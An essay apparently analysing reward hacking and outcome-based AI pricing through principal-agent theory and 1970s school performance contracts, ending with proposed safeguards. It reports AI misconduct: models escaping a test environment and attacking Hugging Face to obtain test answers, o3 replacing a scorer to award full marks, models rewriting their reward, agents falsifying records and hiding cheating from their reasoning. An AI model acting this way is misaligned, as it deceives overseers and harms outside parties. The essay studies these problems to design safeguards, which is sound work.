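Gaming a test can also cause damage outside it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers to a test. OpenAI had earlier found its models exploiting one of its internal systems. It closed the weaknesses they had used but continued training, and within days the models found another way in.

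Users report many smaller incidents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6 percent, as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about an agent that worked properly, so the collection shows that users encounter the problem but not how often.

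None of these studies shows whether charging per result has changed how AI products behave. To find out, a researcher would need to follow the same AI customer-service agent before and after its vendor began charging per resolution, and check whether more customers came back with the same problem. The vendors hold the records for this comparison.

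## Does the incentive problem of the school contracts apply to AI systems?

Without a before-and-after study of an AI product, any prediction has to start from theory. Economists call it a *principal-agent problem* when one party pays another for work that it can't fully observe. A school district and its contractor fit that description, and so do a business and an AI vendor. It is less clear whether a developer and the model it trains fit it, because a model may not want anything.

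### Work that is only partly measured

Older economic models treated a job as a single task. In those models, the main drawback of paying for results was risk, because a worker paid on an unreliable measure can lose money through bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the example of teachers paid by test scores to introduce another drawback. A teacher divides her attention between basic skills, which a test can measure, and skills like curiosity and clear writing, which it mostly can't. If she is paid for the first, she gives up pay for every hour she spends on the second. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her rating.

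They show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Their proof concerns a builder working on someone's home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not how careful or courteous he is. Suppose the builder can move his attention freely between speed and care, he will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for speed then makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on care, so he spends no time on care. With a fixed wage, he has no reason to prefer either and will divide his time as the owner asks.

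The assumptions are extreme. If teaching basic skills instead makes it easier to teach harder ones, a bonus for the basic skills will improve both. This may have happened in Andhra Pradesh, where pupils whose teachers could earn bonuses also did better in subjects that earned no bonus. Paying for a measured result does most harm when the measured work draws effort away from other work.

### When gaming is cheap

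In papers from 1992 and 2002, the economist George Baker studied performance measures that respond to the wrong things. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) gives general formulas for this problem.

Suppose a contractor can put effort into teaching, *a*₁, or into coaching pupils for the test, *a*₂. Only teaching has any value to the district, but the test responds to both:

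- value to the district = *a*₁
- test score = 0.6*a*₁ + 0.8*a*₂
- cost to the contractor = ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂²
- pay = *b* × test score, plus a fixed fee

The number *b* is the strength of the incentive. The contractor increases each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it earned, which gives *a*₁ = 0.6*b* and *a*₂ = 0.8*b*. The *surplus*, meaning the value of the work minus its cost, is then:

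0.6*b* − ½*b*²

The surplus reaches its maximum of 0.18 when *b* is 0.6. If the test had responded only to teaching, the best *b* would have been 1 and the surplus 0.5. With the distorted test, a *b* of 1 yields a surplus of only 0.1, and any *b* above 1.2 makes the contract worse than no work at all.

The table shows what happens if coaching becomes cheaper while the test stays the same. Each row uses the *b* that gives the largest surplus.

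| Case | Best *b* | Teaching | Coaching | Test score | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test responds only to teaching | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Coaching costs as much as teaching | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Coaching costs half as much | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Coaching costs a tenth as much | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The cheaper gaming is, the less pay should depend on the measure. The test score is 0.60 in all three of the lower rows, so a district that looked only at scores would not see that teaching falls by about 85 percent from the first of them to the last. If the district kept *b* at 0.6 after coaching became ten times cheaper, the score would rise to about 4.1, the highest of any contract here, but teaching would stay at 0.36 and the surplus would fall to −0.86, the lowest.

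The best *b* depends only on the relative cost of teaching and coaching. If both costs fell by a factor of ten, the best *b* would return to 0.6 and the surplus would rise to 1.8. This matters because AI can greatly reduce the cost of both honest work and gaming.

Baker proposed judging a measure by how closely its response to each kind of effort matches the principal's goal. On that index, as Budde rescales it, the distorted test scores 0.36 no matter how easy coaching is. Budde objected that the difficulty of each kind of effort also matters, because it affects what the worker does. In the last row of the table, the contract achieves only about 5 percent of the ideal surplus. The same test can therefore be a tolerable or a terrible basis for pay, depending on how easy coaching is.

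Chance errors in the test reduce the best *b* further if the contractor dislikes risk. In Budde's formula, *b* becomes 0.6/(1 + *rσ*²), where *σ*² is the variance of the errors and *r* is how strongly the contractor dislikes risk. If *rσ*² is 0.5, the best *b* falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and the surplus from 0.18 to 0.12. OEO's small firms, paid on a few hundred pupils' gain scores, faced both distortion and chance errors. Chance errors are a much smaller risk for a vendor that bills for thousands of results a week, because they tend to average out, but distortion doesn't average out in the same way. The school record is therefore too pessimistic a guide to the risk from chance errors for such a vendor.

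The example unrealistically lets the score rise without limit. Many AI rewards and fees depend only on passing. A contractor paid only for reaching a score of 1 will use the cheapest mix of teaching and coaching that gets there. That mix is 0.6 units of teaching and 0.8 of coaching when the two cost the same, but 0.09 and 1.18 when coaching costs a tenth as much. Once the fee is high enough to make passing worthwhile, raising it further does not increase teaching.

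### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The same problem can arise in AI systems when a reward leaves out something the developer cares about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that developers can't write a complete reward, for much the same reasons that nobody can write a complete contract. Designers fail to foresee some situations, find others too much work to spell out, and can't measure some of what they want. The paper therefore considers faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

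In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a common fault in rewards, which often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a company might reward its customer-service agent for sending a help article because it believes that articles solve problems. The agent would then earn the same reward even if the article didn't help.

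Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result directly to AI. Fetching coffee involves two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone on the way, though a developer may think of it as one. Similarly, a developer can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but not for consideration toward other drivers. The developer may do better to reward speed less than it could, so that the car doesn't learn to save time by being inconsiderate.

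They also explain why incomplete contracts usually work between people. Suppose a worker agrees to carry boxes across a room for a fixed sum per box, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for each box it moves would knock the vase over.

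The school contractors had similar reasons for restraint. Texarkana replaced Dorsett, and Chicago's schools fired six teachers after testing for cheating. A model has no savings, career or reputation of its own to lose. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but that deters the model only if it cares about those outcomes. The school record is therefore too optimistic a guide to AI systems, because even the worst contractor faced pressures that a training reward leaves out.

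For outcome-based fees, by contrast, the school record understates the chance of recovering money from a large AI vendor that overcharged. Two of OEO's six firms could not cover the advances they might have owed. An AI vendor is a company whose customers can leave, and it usually has enough money to refund them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that AI systems would need some way to consult human norms, as the worker does when she sees the vase. Language models have since become quite good at this. But OpenAI's o3 cheated even though it could identify that cheating went against the user's intention, so a system that can fill in a missing term of the contract won't necessarily follow it.

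### Paying for generated text

Other researchers have applied the theory to the companies that run AI models. Customers usually pay by the *token*, a short piece of text, and can't see which model produced it. A provider can promise its best model but send some requests to a cheaper one, and customers may attribute any bad answers to chance. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, propose paying according to an automatic quality score instead of by the token.

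For a task that either passes or fails, the cheapest contract of this kind pays only for a pass. Suppose the good model costs the provider $3 a task and passes 60 percent of the time, while a cheap one costs $1 and passes 50 percent. If the fee for a pass is *t*, the provider will use the good model only when:

0.6*t* − 3 ≥ 0.5*t* − 1

The fee must therefore be at least $20, and the customer pays an average of $12 a task for work that costs $3. If the good model passed 90 percent of the time, a fee of $5 would be enough and the average payment would fall to $4.50. The closer the two models' pass rates, the more the customer has to pay to get the better one.

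Saig and colleagues calculated contracts from the published results of three models on two sets of programming tasks. The easier set needed the more expensive contract, because the models' pass rates on it were closer together. Not knowing the provider's exact costs added about 15 percent to the payment.

These contracts are designed for a noisy measure, and they assume that both sides know how often each model passes. Gaming would undermine that assumption. If the provider trained the cheap model on the scoring procedure until it also passed 60 percent of the time, without doing better work, no fee would be high enough to make the provider choose the good one. A vendor that trains a model on signals close to the ones it bills by, as Fin does, could cause this problem unintentionally.

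Paying per success can fail even if nobody games the score. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, consider a client who leaves as soon as one attempt succeeds, such as someone who wants a single theorem proved. The provider earns one fee whichever model it uses, so it prefers the one with the lower cost per success. On one leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 percent of software tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 percent, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run. Each success with Opus therefore cost about 2.75 times as much, so a provider with such a client would make more profit using Sonnet.

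Their solution bases payment on the whole record of passes and failures. Whenever the client leaves, the provider gets a fixed sum if that record is at least as likely to have come from the good model as from the cheap one, and nothing otherwise. In calculations with the leaderboard's figures, one such contract gave a provider reason to use the promised Claude model instead of any other Claude model listed. But no real provider took part, and the design assumes that the client has enough bargaining power to set the terms.

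The cost of checking also limits what a contract can achieve. In an example from Saig, Garbuz and colleagues' *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but the customer must spend another 1 to check it, which leaves the customer with nothing. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) adds that if a better model's longer answers cost more to verify, the customer may favour a worse model. Paying the testing contractor was a similar burden for OEO.

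### Does a model want its reward?

The argument so far assumes that the recipient wants the payment. A provider does, but researchers disagree about whether a model in training wants its reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, describes one such dispute. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that models generally won't want reward, while the writer Gwern thinks that many will.

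Turner argues that training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens steps such as noticing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about reward at the time, training had no such thought to strengthen. The robot may end up wanting to tidy rooms, or wanting nothing at all, rather than wanting reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but didn't make most of them want as many children as possible.

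Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of training methods. Some systems, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, search ahead for the moves with the highest predicted scores. Turner was writing about simpler methods, like the training step described earlier, which strengthen successful attempts without searching ahead. Some of the disagreement is also about words, since the training procedure clearly aims at reward, but that doesn't settle what the trained model aims at.

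Turner's conclusion is less certain for language models, because the text they are trained on before reinforcement learning includes discussion of rewards and graders. If a model already reasons about what a grader will reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning along with the model's other reasoning. Turner accepts this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to appear without special encouragement. In one Anthropic experiment, a model that could rewrite its own reward did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. OpenAI saw partly trained models reasoning about their graders, which suggests reward-seeking, but such reasoning is hard to interpret because a model might consider the grader only to work out what the task requires.

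Training can teach a model to game a measure even if the model wants nothing. The contractor in the worked example coached because coaching was cheap, and in training, how often the model tries an action matters in the way that cost did for the contractor. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task, of which two solve it properly and six pass by storing the expected answers. All eight get the same reward, so training strengthens the shortcut three times as often as it strengthens real skill, and the shortcut can become the model's usual approach.

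The theory's advice also applies to AI systems. Here *b* corresponds to how heavily and for how long the developer trains on the measure. A developer that knows its test is easy to game should train on it less, or give it less weight among other measures.

The dispute matters more for deterrence. A contractor can change its behaviour the day it hears about a new fine, but a model that cheats because training strengthened the habit may keep cheating until its training includes the fine. The school record therefore overstates how well announcing a fine would work, at least when the fine is aimed at the model and not at the company selling it.

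The comparison with school contracts may also be too pessimistic. A school contractor wanted its fee throughout the contract, so it always had a reason to look for new loopholes. If Turner is right, a model has no such incentive once training ends and will mostly repeat the tricks it has already learned. Removing a trick in training could then solve more of the problem than catching a dishonest contractor does. Some targets would still be unsafe to give an agent, since Li and colleagues found agents falsifying records when a target appeared only in their instructions.

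Economic theory also assumes that people dislike effort and avoid it when nobody can see, which needs testing for AI systems. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) treats this as an open question. It sets up a game in which one language agent can, at some sacrifice to itself, ask questions whose answers mainly help the next agent. Researchers can then observe whether it asks them.

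### Practice and copying

A school contractor's teachers could try only a few approaches in their one year. Reinforcement learning can make thousands of attempts at a task and keep whatever scores well, so it is more likely to find a loophole without any hint that one exists, as happened in IBM Research's experiment. A flawed measure will therefore fail sooner with AI systems than we would expect from the school contracts.

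The same practice can also produce real skill. OEO's firms probably didn't know how to teach better, whereas AI training can produce methods that its designers don't know. The reviews of AI-written code that METR collected also suggest that high scores partly reflect real ability. On this point, the school record is too pessimistic a guide. A flawed reward can still greatly improve an AI system, so it is harder to give up than a contract that achieved nothing.

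A trick also spreads further once a model has learned it, so predictions based on the school record would greatly underestimate the scale of the damage. Dorsett had about 400 pupils, and to copy its coaching, another firm would have had to obtain the test and train its own teachers. An AI developer puts the same model into every copy of a product. If a model handles two million conversations a week, as Fin did in early 2026, and a learned trick affects 1 percent of them, 20,000 customers a week will encounter it. The copies make the same mistake in the same circumstances, so using more of them doesn't cancel it out.

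However, copying can make a fault easier to repair, because the developer can fix it once and replace every copy at the same time, whereas a school district had to correct its teachers one by one. A fault that recurs thousands of times is also easier to notice than one teacher's misconduct, if someone reviews the conversations together.

### What a buyer of AI can check

An AI system's performance can be measured more accurately than the school record suggests. Taking a test changes a pupil slightly, and OEO couldn't go back to September to redo the pretests that went wrong. A developer can save a copy of a model, give it a new test and return to the saved copy as often as it likes. If the testing conditions were poor, the developer can repeat the test the next day.

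Copies of a model also make much better control groups than OEO's, which were badly matched, because the copies start out identical. A researcher can give two copies the same work, set a sales target for only one, and see whether that one lies more. If each copy does 1,000 runs and lies in about half of them, chance will typically produce a difference of about two percentage points, and more runs will reduce it. The school record therefore makes fair comparisons look much harder than they are with AI systems. But customers can't be copied, so a business that wants to know whether an agent does better than its human staff still has to assign customers to one or the other at random.

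Developers can also log every command an agent runs and every file it changes, whereas the monitors at OEO's tests couldn't see what pupils had practised beforehand. A log like this would have shown whether Dorsett's lessons contained the test questions. It is less useful for working out why an agent did something, since AISI found that models' written reasoning often left out their cheating. The school contracts are therefore too pessimistic a guide to detecting what an AI system did, but not to judging its motives.

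A buyer can also choose among AI systems more easily than a district could choose among firms. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that companies can offset a poor performance measure by choosing the right managers. OEO had to rely largely on its contractors' promises, but a business can look up how often different models cheated on the same private test, such as Gray Swan's, and then try a few on its own work before signing a contract.

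Most of these advantages belong to whoever controls the model. A business that uses an agent over the internet usually can't save a copy of it, and sees only the parts of the log the vendor provides. The vendor may also change the model after the business has tested it. Saig and colleagues cite a study of many detection methods, which found that such a substitution is hard to detect from the responses alone. Unless the contract gives the business more access, it has to judge the service from a sample of the results, as a school district did.

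## Which safeguards would carry over to AI agents?

OEO needed protections because it could not watch every lesson, and a business that buys an AI service often cannot watch everything the system does either. Some of OEO's protections should work better with AI systems than they did in schools, because software is easy to test repeatedly. Others depend on access that only the developer can give.

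### Separate tests for payment and evaluation

OEO judged its programmes on a test that did not affect the firms' pay, although it seems never to have compared those results with the results on the tests that did. A developer can likewise reward a model on one set of tasks during training and judge the trained model on another. A business can pay a vendor for each case the vendor counts as resolved, and judge the service by how many customers contact the business again within a month.

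METR's reviews of AI-written code show that a second measure can reveal problems the first one misses. A company that paid for every repair that passed the automatic tests would have bought a lot of code that its own maintainers would reject.

The evaluation test loses its value if the developer also uses it to choose between models. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of an agent on the same 400 tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 70 percent. Chance typically shifts each score by about 2.3 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 74 percent. That score overstates the agent's ability by about four points, even if nobody cheats. The developer needs to test the chosen version once on new tasks to get a fair score.

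This safeguard carries over well, as long as someone compares the two results.

### Tests the agent has not seen

OEO gave each of three payment tests to a random third of the pupils, and pay-for-percentile schemes let examiners write new questions every year. The AI counterpart is a *held-out test*, which the tester keeps from the model and its developer until it is used. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. A tester can also vary a task's details at random. For example, the tester might ask a customer-service agent to refund a $40 kettle in one run and a $65 lamp that the customer returned a day late in the next.

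Varying the test in this way takes little effort and makes memorised answers useless, but it doesn't stop a trick that works on every version. OpenAI's o3, for example, replaced a scoring program with one that always gave full marks, and new questions would not have prevented that. The tester also has to run the scorer on a computer the agent cannot access.

Test questions are harder to keep secret than they were in schools. A business that tests a vendor's agent over the internet sends its questions to the vendor, which could train on them. The business therefore needs new questions each time, or a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping the old ones.

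A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this *evaluation awareness* among the reasons for not relying on tests of a finished model. It matters little when testing skill, because the tester wants the agent's best work, but it matters a great deal when testing honesty. Checking a random sample of the agent's real work largely avoids the problem. Held-out tests carry over, but a buyer should combine them with such checks.

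### Checking the training data

OEO paid a contractor to look for test questions in the firms' teaching materials. The AI version is a program that searches training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. It can cover far more text than a human auditor could read, but it can miss translated or reworded questions.

The auditor should also look at the tasks a model practices on during reinforcement learning. A developer can drill a model on a test's format without using any of its questions, as Texas schools may have done with their pupils. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a similar worry in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) about tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. She writes that it is hard to tell whether training just taught models to game these tests. An auditor who could read the practice tasks could reduce that doubt.

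A few outsiders are now getting such access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise to show its assessors training data, source code and saved copies of models where their work requires it. Apollo Research will use this access to examine whether training gave models a reason to work covertly against their developers. The work has just begun and has produced no results yet.

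Data audits would carry over only for evaluators who can see the training data, and most buyers never will. Buyers can still compare an agent's scores on old and new questions. If it solves 80 percent of published tasks but 60 percent of equally hard ones written after its training ended, it probably saw some of the published tasks or their answers in training. Neither method detects an agent that looks up answers during the test. Cursor discovered such lookups only by reviewing the attempts themselves.

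### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator exposed the coaching in Texarkana, and GAO's auditors later explained what had gone wrong in the federal experiment. AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators mainly study whether advanced models are dangerous, so they won't check a customer's bill, but some also examine reward hacking.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees can use much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic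 дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples of these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, came under a broader rule that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In response, METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

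A House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Redaction doesn't always matter this much. METR ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's rights also didn't stop METR from disagreeing with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

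GAO sent OEO a draft of its report in February 1973, took account of the agency's comments and printed its letter as an appendix, so readers could weigh OEO's response against the findings. AI companies have a better case for secrecy than OEO did, because some details could help rivals or criminals. But a neutral third party, rather than the company, could decide which redactions are necessary.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. One is Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. The terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's account.

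| Evaluator at OpenAI | Work | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | Six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
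| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings unredacted, including those about internal models.

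OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says it doesn't have this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees the company hasn't approved in advance.

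The school record supports Von Arx, since no test score would have revealed the sleeping pupils or the missing books.

More companies are about to hire auditors. The six that signed a White House accord in September agreed on December 3 to appoint an outside auditor and an internal safety team by December 31. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies' standards for safety controls are not due until January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the auditors may arrive before there are agreed standards to audit against. OEO made a similar mistake when it chose its testing contractor less than two weeks before school began in several districts. GAO found that the contractor was not adequately prepared to test 27,000 pupils. Anthropic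 and OpenAI are in a better position because they have already started working with auditors.

Another difficulty is keeping evaluators financially independent. OEO paid its testing contractor the same whether scores rose or fell. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. If much of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, it would be hard to call Accenture independent. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

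Outside evaluation carries over to AI agents, with changes. METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows that outside evaluators can reach findings unwelcome to the company, but AI companies still choose their evaluators and control much of what the public can check.

### Critics with opposed interests

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against this view, but friendship could still influence its judgement in less clear-cut cases.

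The Seattle teachers' union had no such ties to the contractors. For AI agents, comparable critics include rival vendors, consumer groups, and unions whose members an agent might replace. In a customer-service contract, the most useful critics may be the employees who take over when the agent fails, because they hear from customers whose problems the vendor has already billed as resolved. They may also fear for their jobs, so the business should check their complaints against its records.

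Campbell wanted evaluators to collect criticism systematically from a programme's staff, its clients and their families. If the criticism contradicted the figures, he thought they should distrust the figures until they understood why the two disagreed. If an AI agent's resolution rate rises while employees report more angry callers, the business should find the reason before it renews the contract.

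A business could also pay a rival vendor for each false resolution it finds. The rival would search hard, but it would also want to call every doubtful case false, so a neutral reviewer would have to confirm each one. Monitoring by parties with opposing interests carries over only if the business lets them see the conversations, because outsiders can't observe an agent's work the way teachers could observe what happened in their schools.

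### Rules set before the results

OEO made firms agree to some changes before they saw their scores, but rewrote the rules on lost teaching time afterwards. GAO found that OEO had also changed the rules earlier, when choosing the firms, by judging their proposals on criteria other than those it had advertised. This violated federal procurement regulations.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show why this matters for AI. They depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating. If a fee had depended on the estimate, the buyer and seller could each have proposed the counting rule that favored them. A contract should therefore specify in advance how to treat cheating, unclear cases and breakdowns.

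The contract should also cover changes of model, since a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The business can require the new model to pass a held-out test before its results count towards payment.

No contract will cover every situation. When a gap appears, the two sides can agree on a rule while a third party holds back the results that the rule would affect, as OEO did in June 1971. This safeguard takes little effort and carries over to AI agents almost unchanged.

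### Delayed payment, refunds and bonds

Only one of OEO's six firms obtained a repayment bond, and Gary's contract ended before its refund guarantee came due. Delaying payment is much easier with AI fees, because results arrive daily and most problems show up within weeks. A vendor that waits an extra 30 days for $7,200 loses about $59 if it borrows at 10 percent a year. OEO's firms would have had to pay teachers for most of a school year while they waited for their fees.

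Delaying payment gives dissatisfied customers time to come back. Fin already removes a charge when the customer returns to the same conversation, and a longer delay would let a business also count customers who phone instead. Large vendors can afford refunds, so a bond matters mainly when the vendor is small.

Some mistakes cost far more than the fee. Refunding $0.99 is little help to a business whose agent has deleted its customer records. Insurance could cover such a loss, and an insurer would want to inspect the agent first. But a fully insured vendor has less reason to be careful, so the policy should make the vendor bear part of the loss.

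These protections deter the vendor but not the model. However, a developer can use the delayed results in the next round of training by scoring an answer as a failure if the customer later came back.

### A comparison group under the same checks

OEO's control schools usually had stronger pupils than the firms did, and nobody monitored the teaching in those schools. A business can do better by assigning customers at random to an agent or an employee and following up both groups in the same way. If it telephoned only the agent's customers, the calls could solve some of their problems and make the agent look better than it was.

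Comparison groups carry over to AI agents, and random assignment makes them more reliable than OEO's. METR's code reviews included a comparison group, with maintainers judging human repairs as well as the models'. Without it, readers might have blamed the models for every rejection.

### Weaker incentives and several measures

Matthew Arnold wanted less of the grant to English schools to depend on examinations, and economic theory supports this approach when a measure is easy to game. A business can do the same by paying an AI vendor partly in a flat fee, and an AI developer can rely less on a doubtful measure in training.

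Another option is to use several measures, though the management scholar V. F. Ridgway doubted in 1956 that this solved the problem. Separate measures leave a worker to guess how much each one matters, while combining them into a single score gives the worker a new target.

His doubt about combined scores applies directly to AI training, which usually reduces each attempt to one number. Suppose the reward is 50 percent for solving the problem, 30 percent for politeness and 20 percent for brevity, each scored from 0 to 1. Raising the politeness score from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.12 to the reward, as much as raising the problem-solving score by 0.24. If politeness is easier to learn, training will produce a more polite agent that solves few extra problems. The developer can limit this by making some measures requirements, so that an answer that breaks the refund rules gets no reward, however polite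 it is.

Weaker incentives carry over to AI agents. Extra measures are worth adding only if they have different weaknesses, so that the same trick can't raise them all. Fin's comparison of silent and confirmed resolutions would not expose a vendor that slowed its replies, because the delay raises both. In Rwanda, combining test results with classroom observation improved pupils' learning.

### An accepted way to report failure

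The firms OEO hired could complain that a target was unreasonable, and they often did. An agent in training may gain nothing by complaining. If a task is impossible, the agent scores 0 for honestly reporting that and 1 for cheating in a way that passes the test.

The *ImpossibleBench* experiments suggest that permission to stop can reduce cheating, at least on short problems, where GPT-5 rarely cheated under the strictest instructions. Those instructions differed from the others in other ways too, so the option to stop may not explain the whole reduction.

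A developer could also reward agents for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, but it needs a way to check those reports. If completing a task earned 1 point and reporting it impossible earned 0.3, an agent would score higher on average by giving up on any task it had less than a 30 percent chance of completing. The developer can avoid this by including tasks it knows to be impossible and rewarding the report only on those.

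Such a reward gives the agent a reason to report honestly, whereas inoculation prompting permits cheating. But developers should be cautious about building any misconduct detector into the training reward, because a model can learn to hide misconduct from the detector instead of stopping it.

### A customer-service contract rewritten

Suppose a business has 20,000 customer conversations a month. Its agent helps 12,000 customers, hands 6,000 to employees, and loses 2,000 who give up. The vendor bills for 14,000 resolutions at $0.99 each, or $13,860. A safer contract could have these terms:

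- The business pays a flat $6,000 a month, plus $0.60 for each real resolution and $0.10 for each customer the agent hands to an employee.
- A resolution is real if the customer got what they asked for and didn't have to contact the business about it again, by any route, within 30 days.
- After the 30 days, an outside reviewer checks 400 of the claimed resolutions at random. The business chooses the reviewer and pays the same for every check.
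- The share that fails in the sample reduces the payment for all claimed resolutions.
- A new model must pass a private test before the vendor switches to it.
- Once a year, the business sends 400 random customers straight to employees and compares them with 400 who started with the agent.

If the sample is accurate, the vendor receives $6,000 + $7,200 + $600 = $13,800, almost the same as before, but its incentives are quite different. Each false resolution in the sample represents 35 in the full bill, so it costs the vendor 35 × $0.60 = $21. On average, the vendor earns nothing from a customer who gives up and ten cents from one it hands over.

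At this scale, the model described earlier, which helped slightly fewer customers and made it harder to reach a human, helps 11,800 customers, hands over 5,600 and loses 2,600. Switching to it would earn the vendor an extra $396 a month under the old terms but reduce its earnings by $160 a month under the new ones.

If each check takes six minutes and the reviewer costs $30 an hour, 400 checks cost $1,200 a month. With one claimed resolution in seven false, the sample will usually estimate that share to within 3.4 percentage points, or about $290 of the bill. The cost depends on the number of checks and not on the size of the business:

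| Conversations a month | Bill | Cost of 400 checks | Checks as a share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $690 | $1,200 | 174% |
| 20,000 | $13,800 | $1,200 | 8.7% |
| 200,000 | $138,000 | $1,200 | 0.9% |

The smallest business could check 100 conversations every three months instead. That would cost $300, about 14 percent of its bill for the period, and double the margin of error to nearly seven points. If it doesn't run these checks, a mostly flat fee would be safer.

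Customers who don't answer the reviewer are a bigger problem than sampling error. Suppose the reviewer can settle 320 of the 400 cases and finds 46 false. The false share would be 11.5 percent if all 80 unsettled cases were real resolutions and 31.5 percent if none were. The bill would differ by $1,680 between the two, so the contract needs a rule for unsettled cases before the first sample. The reviewer can settle some of those cases from account records, which show whether a promised refund was paid.

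The yearly comparison would cost about $4,400 if an employee's time costs $5 a conversation and the reviewer checks both groups. Chance typically produces a difference of about three percentage points between groups of 400, so the comparison would reveal a large advantage for the agent or the employees but could miss a small one.

### Verdicts

| Safeguard | School evidence | AI evidence | Verdict |
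|---|---|---|---|
| Separate payment and evaluation tests | OEO had both but seems not to have compared them | Maintainers would reject half to two-thirds of code that passed automatic tests | Carries over |
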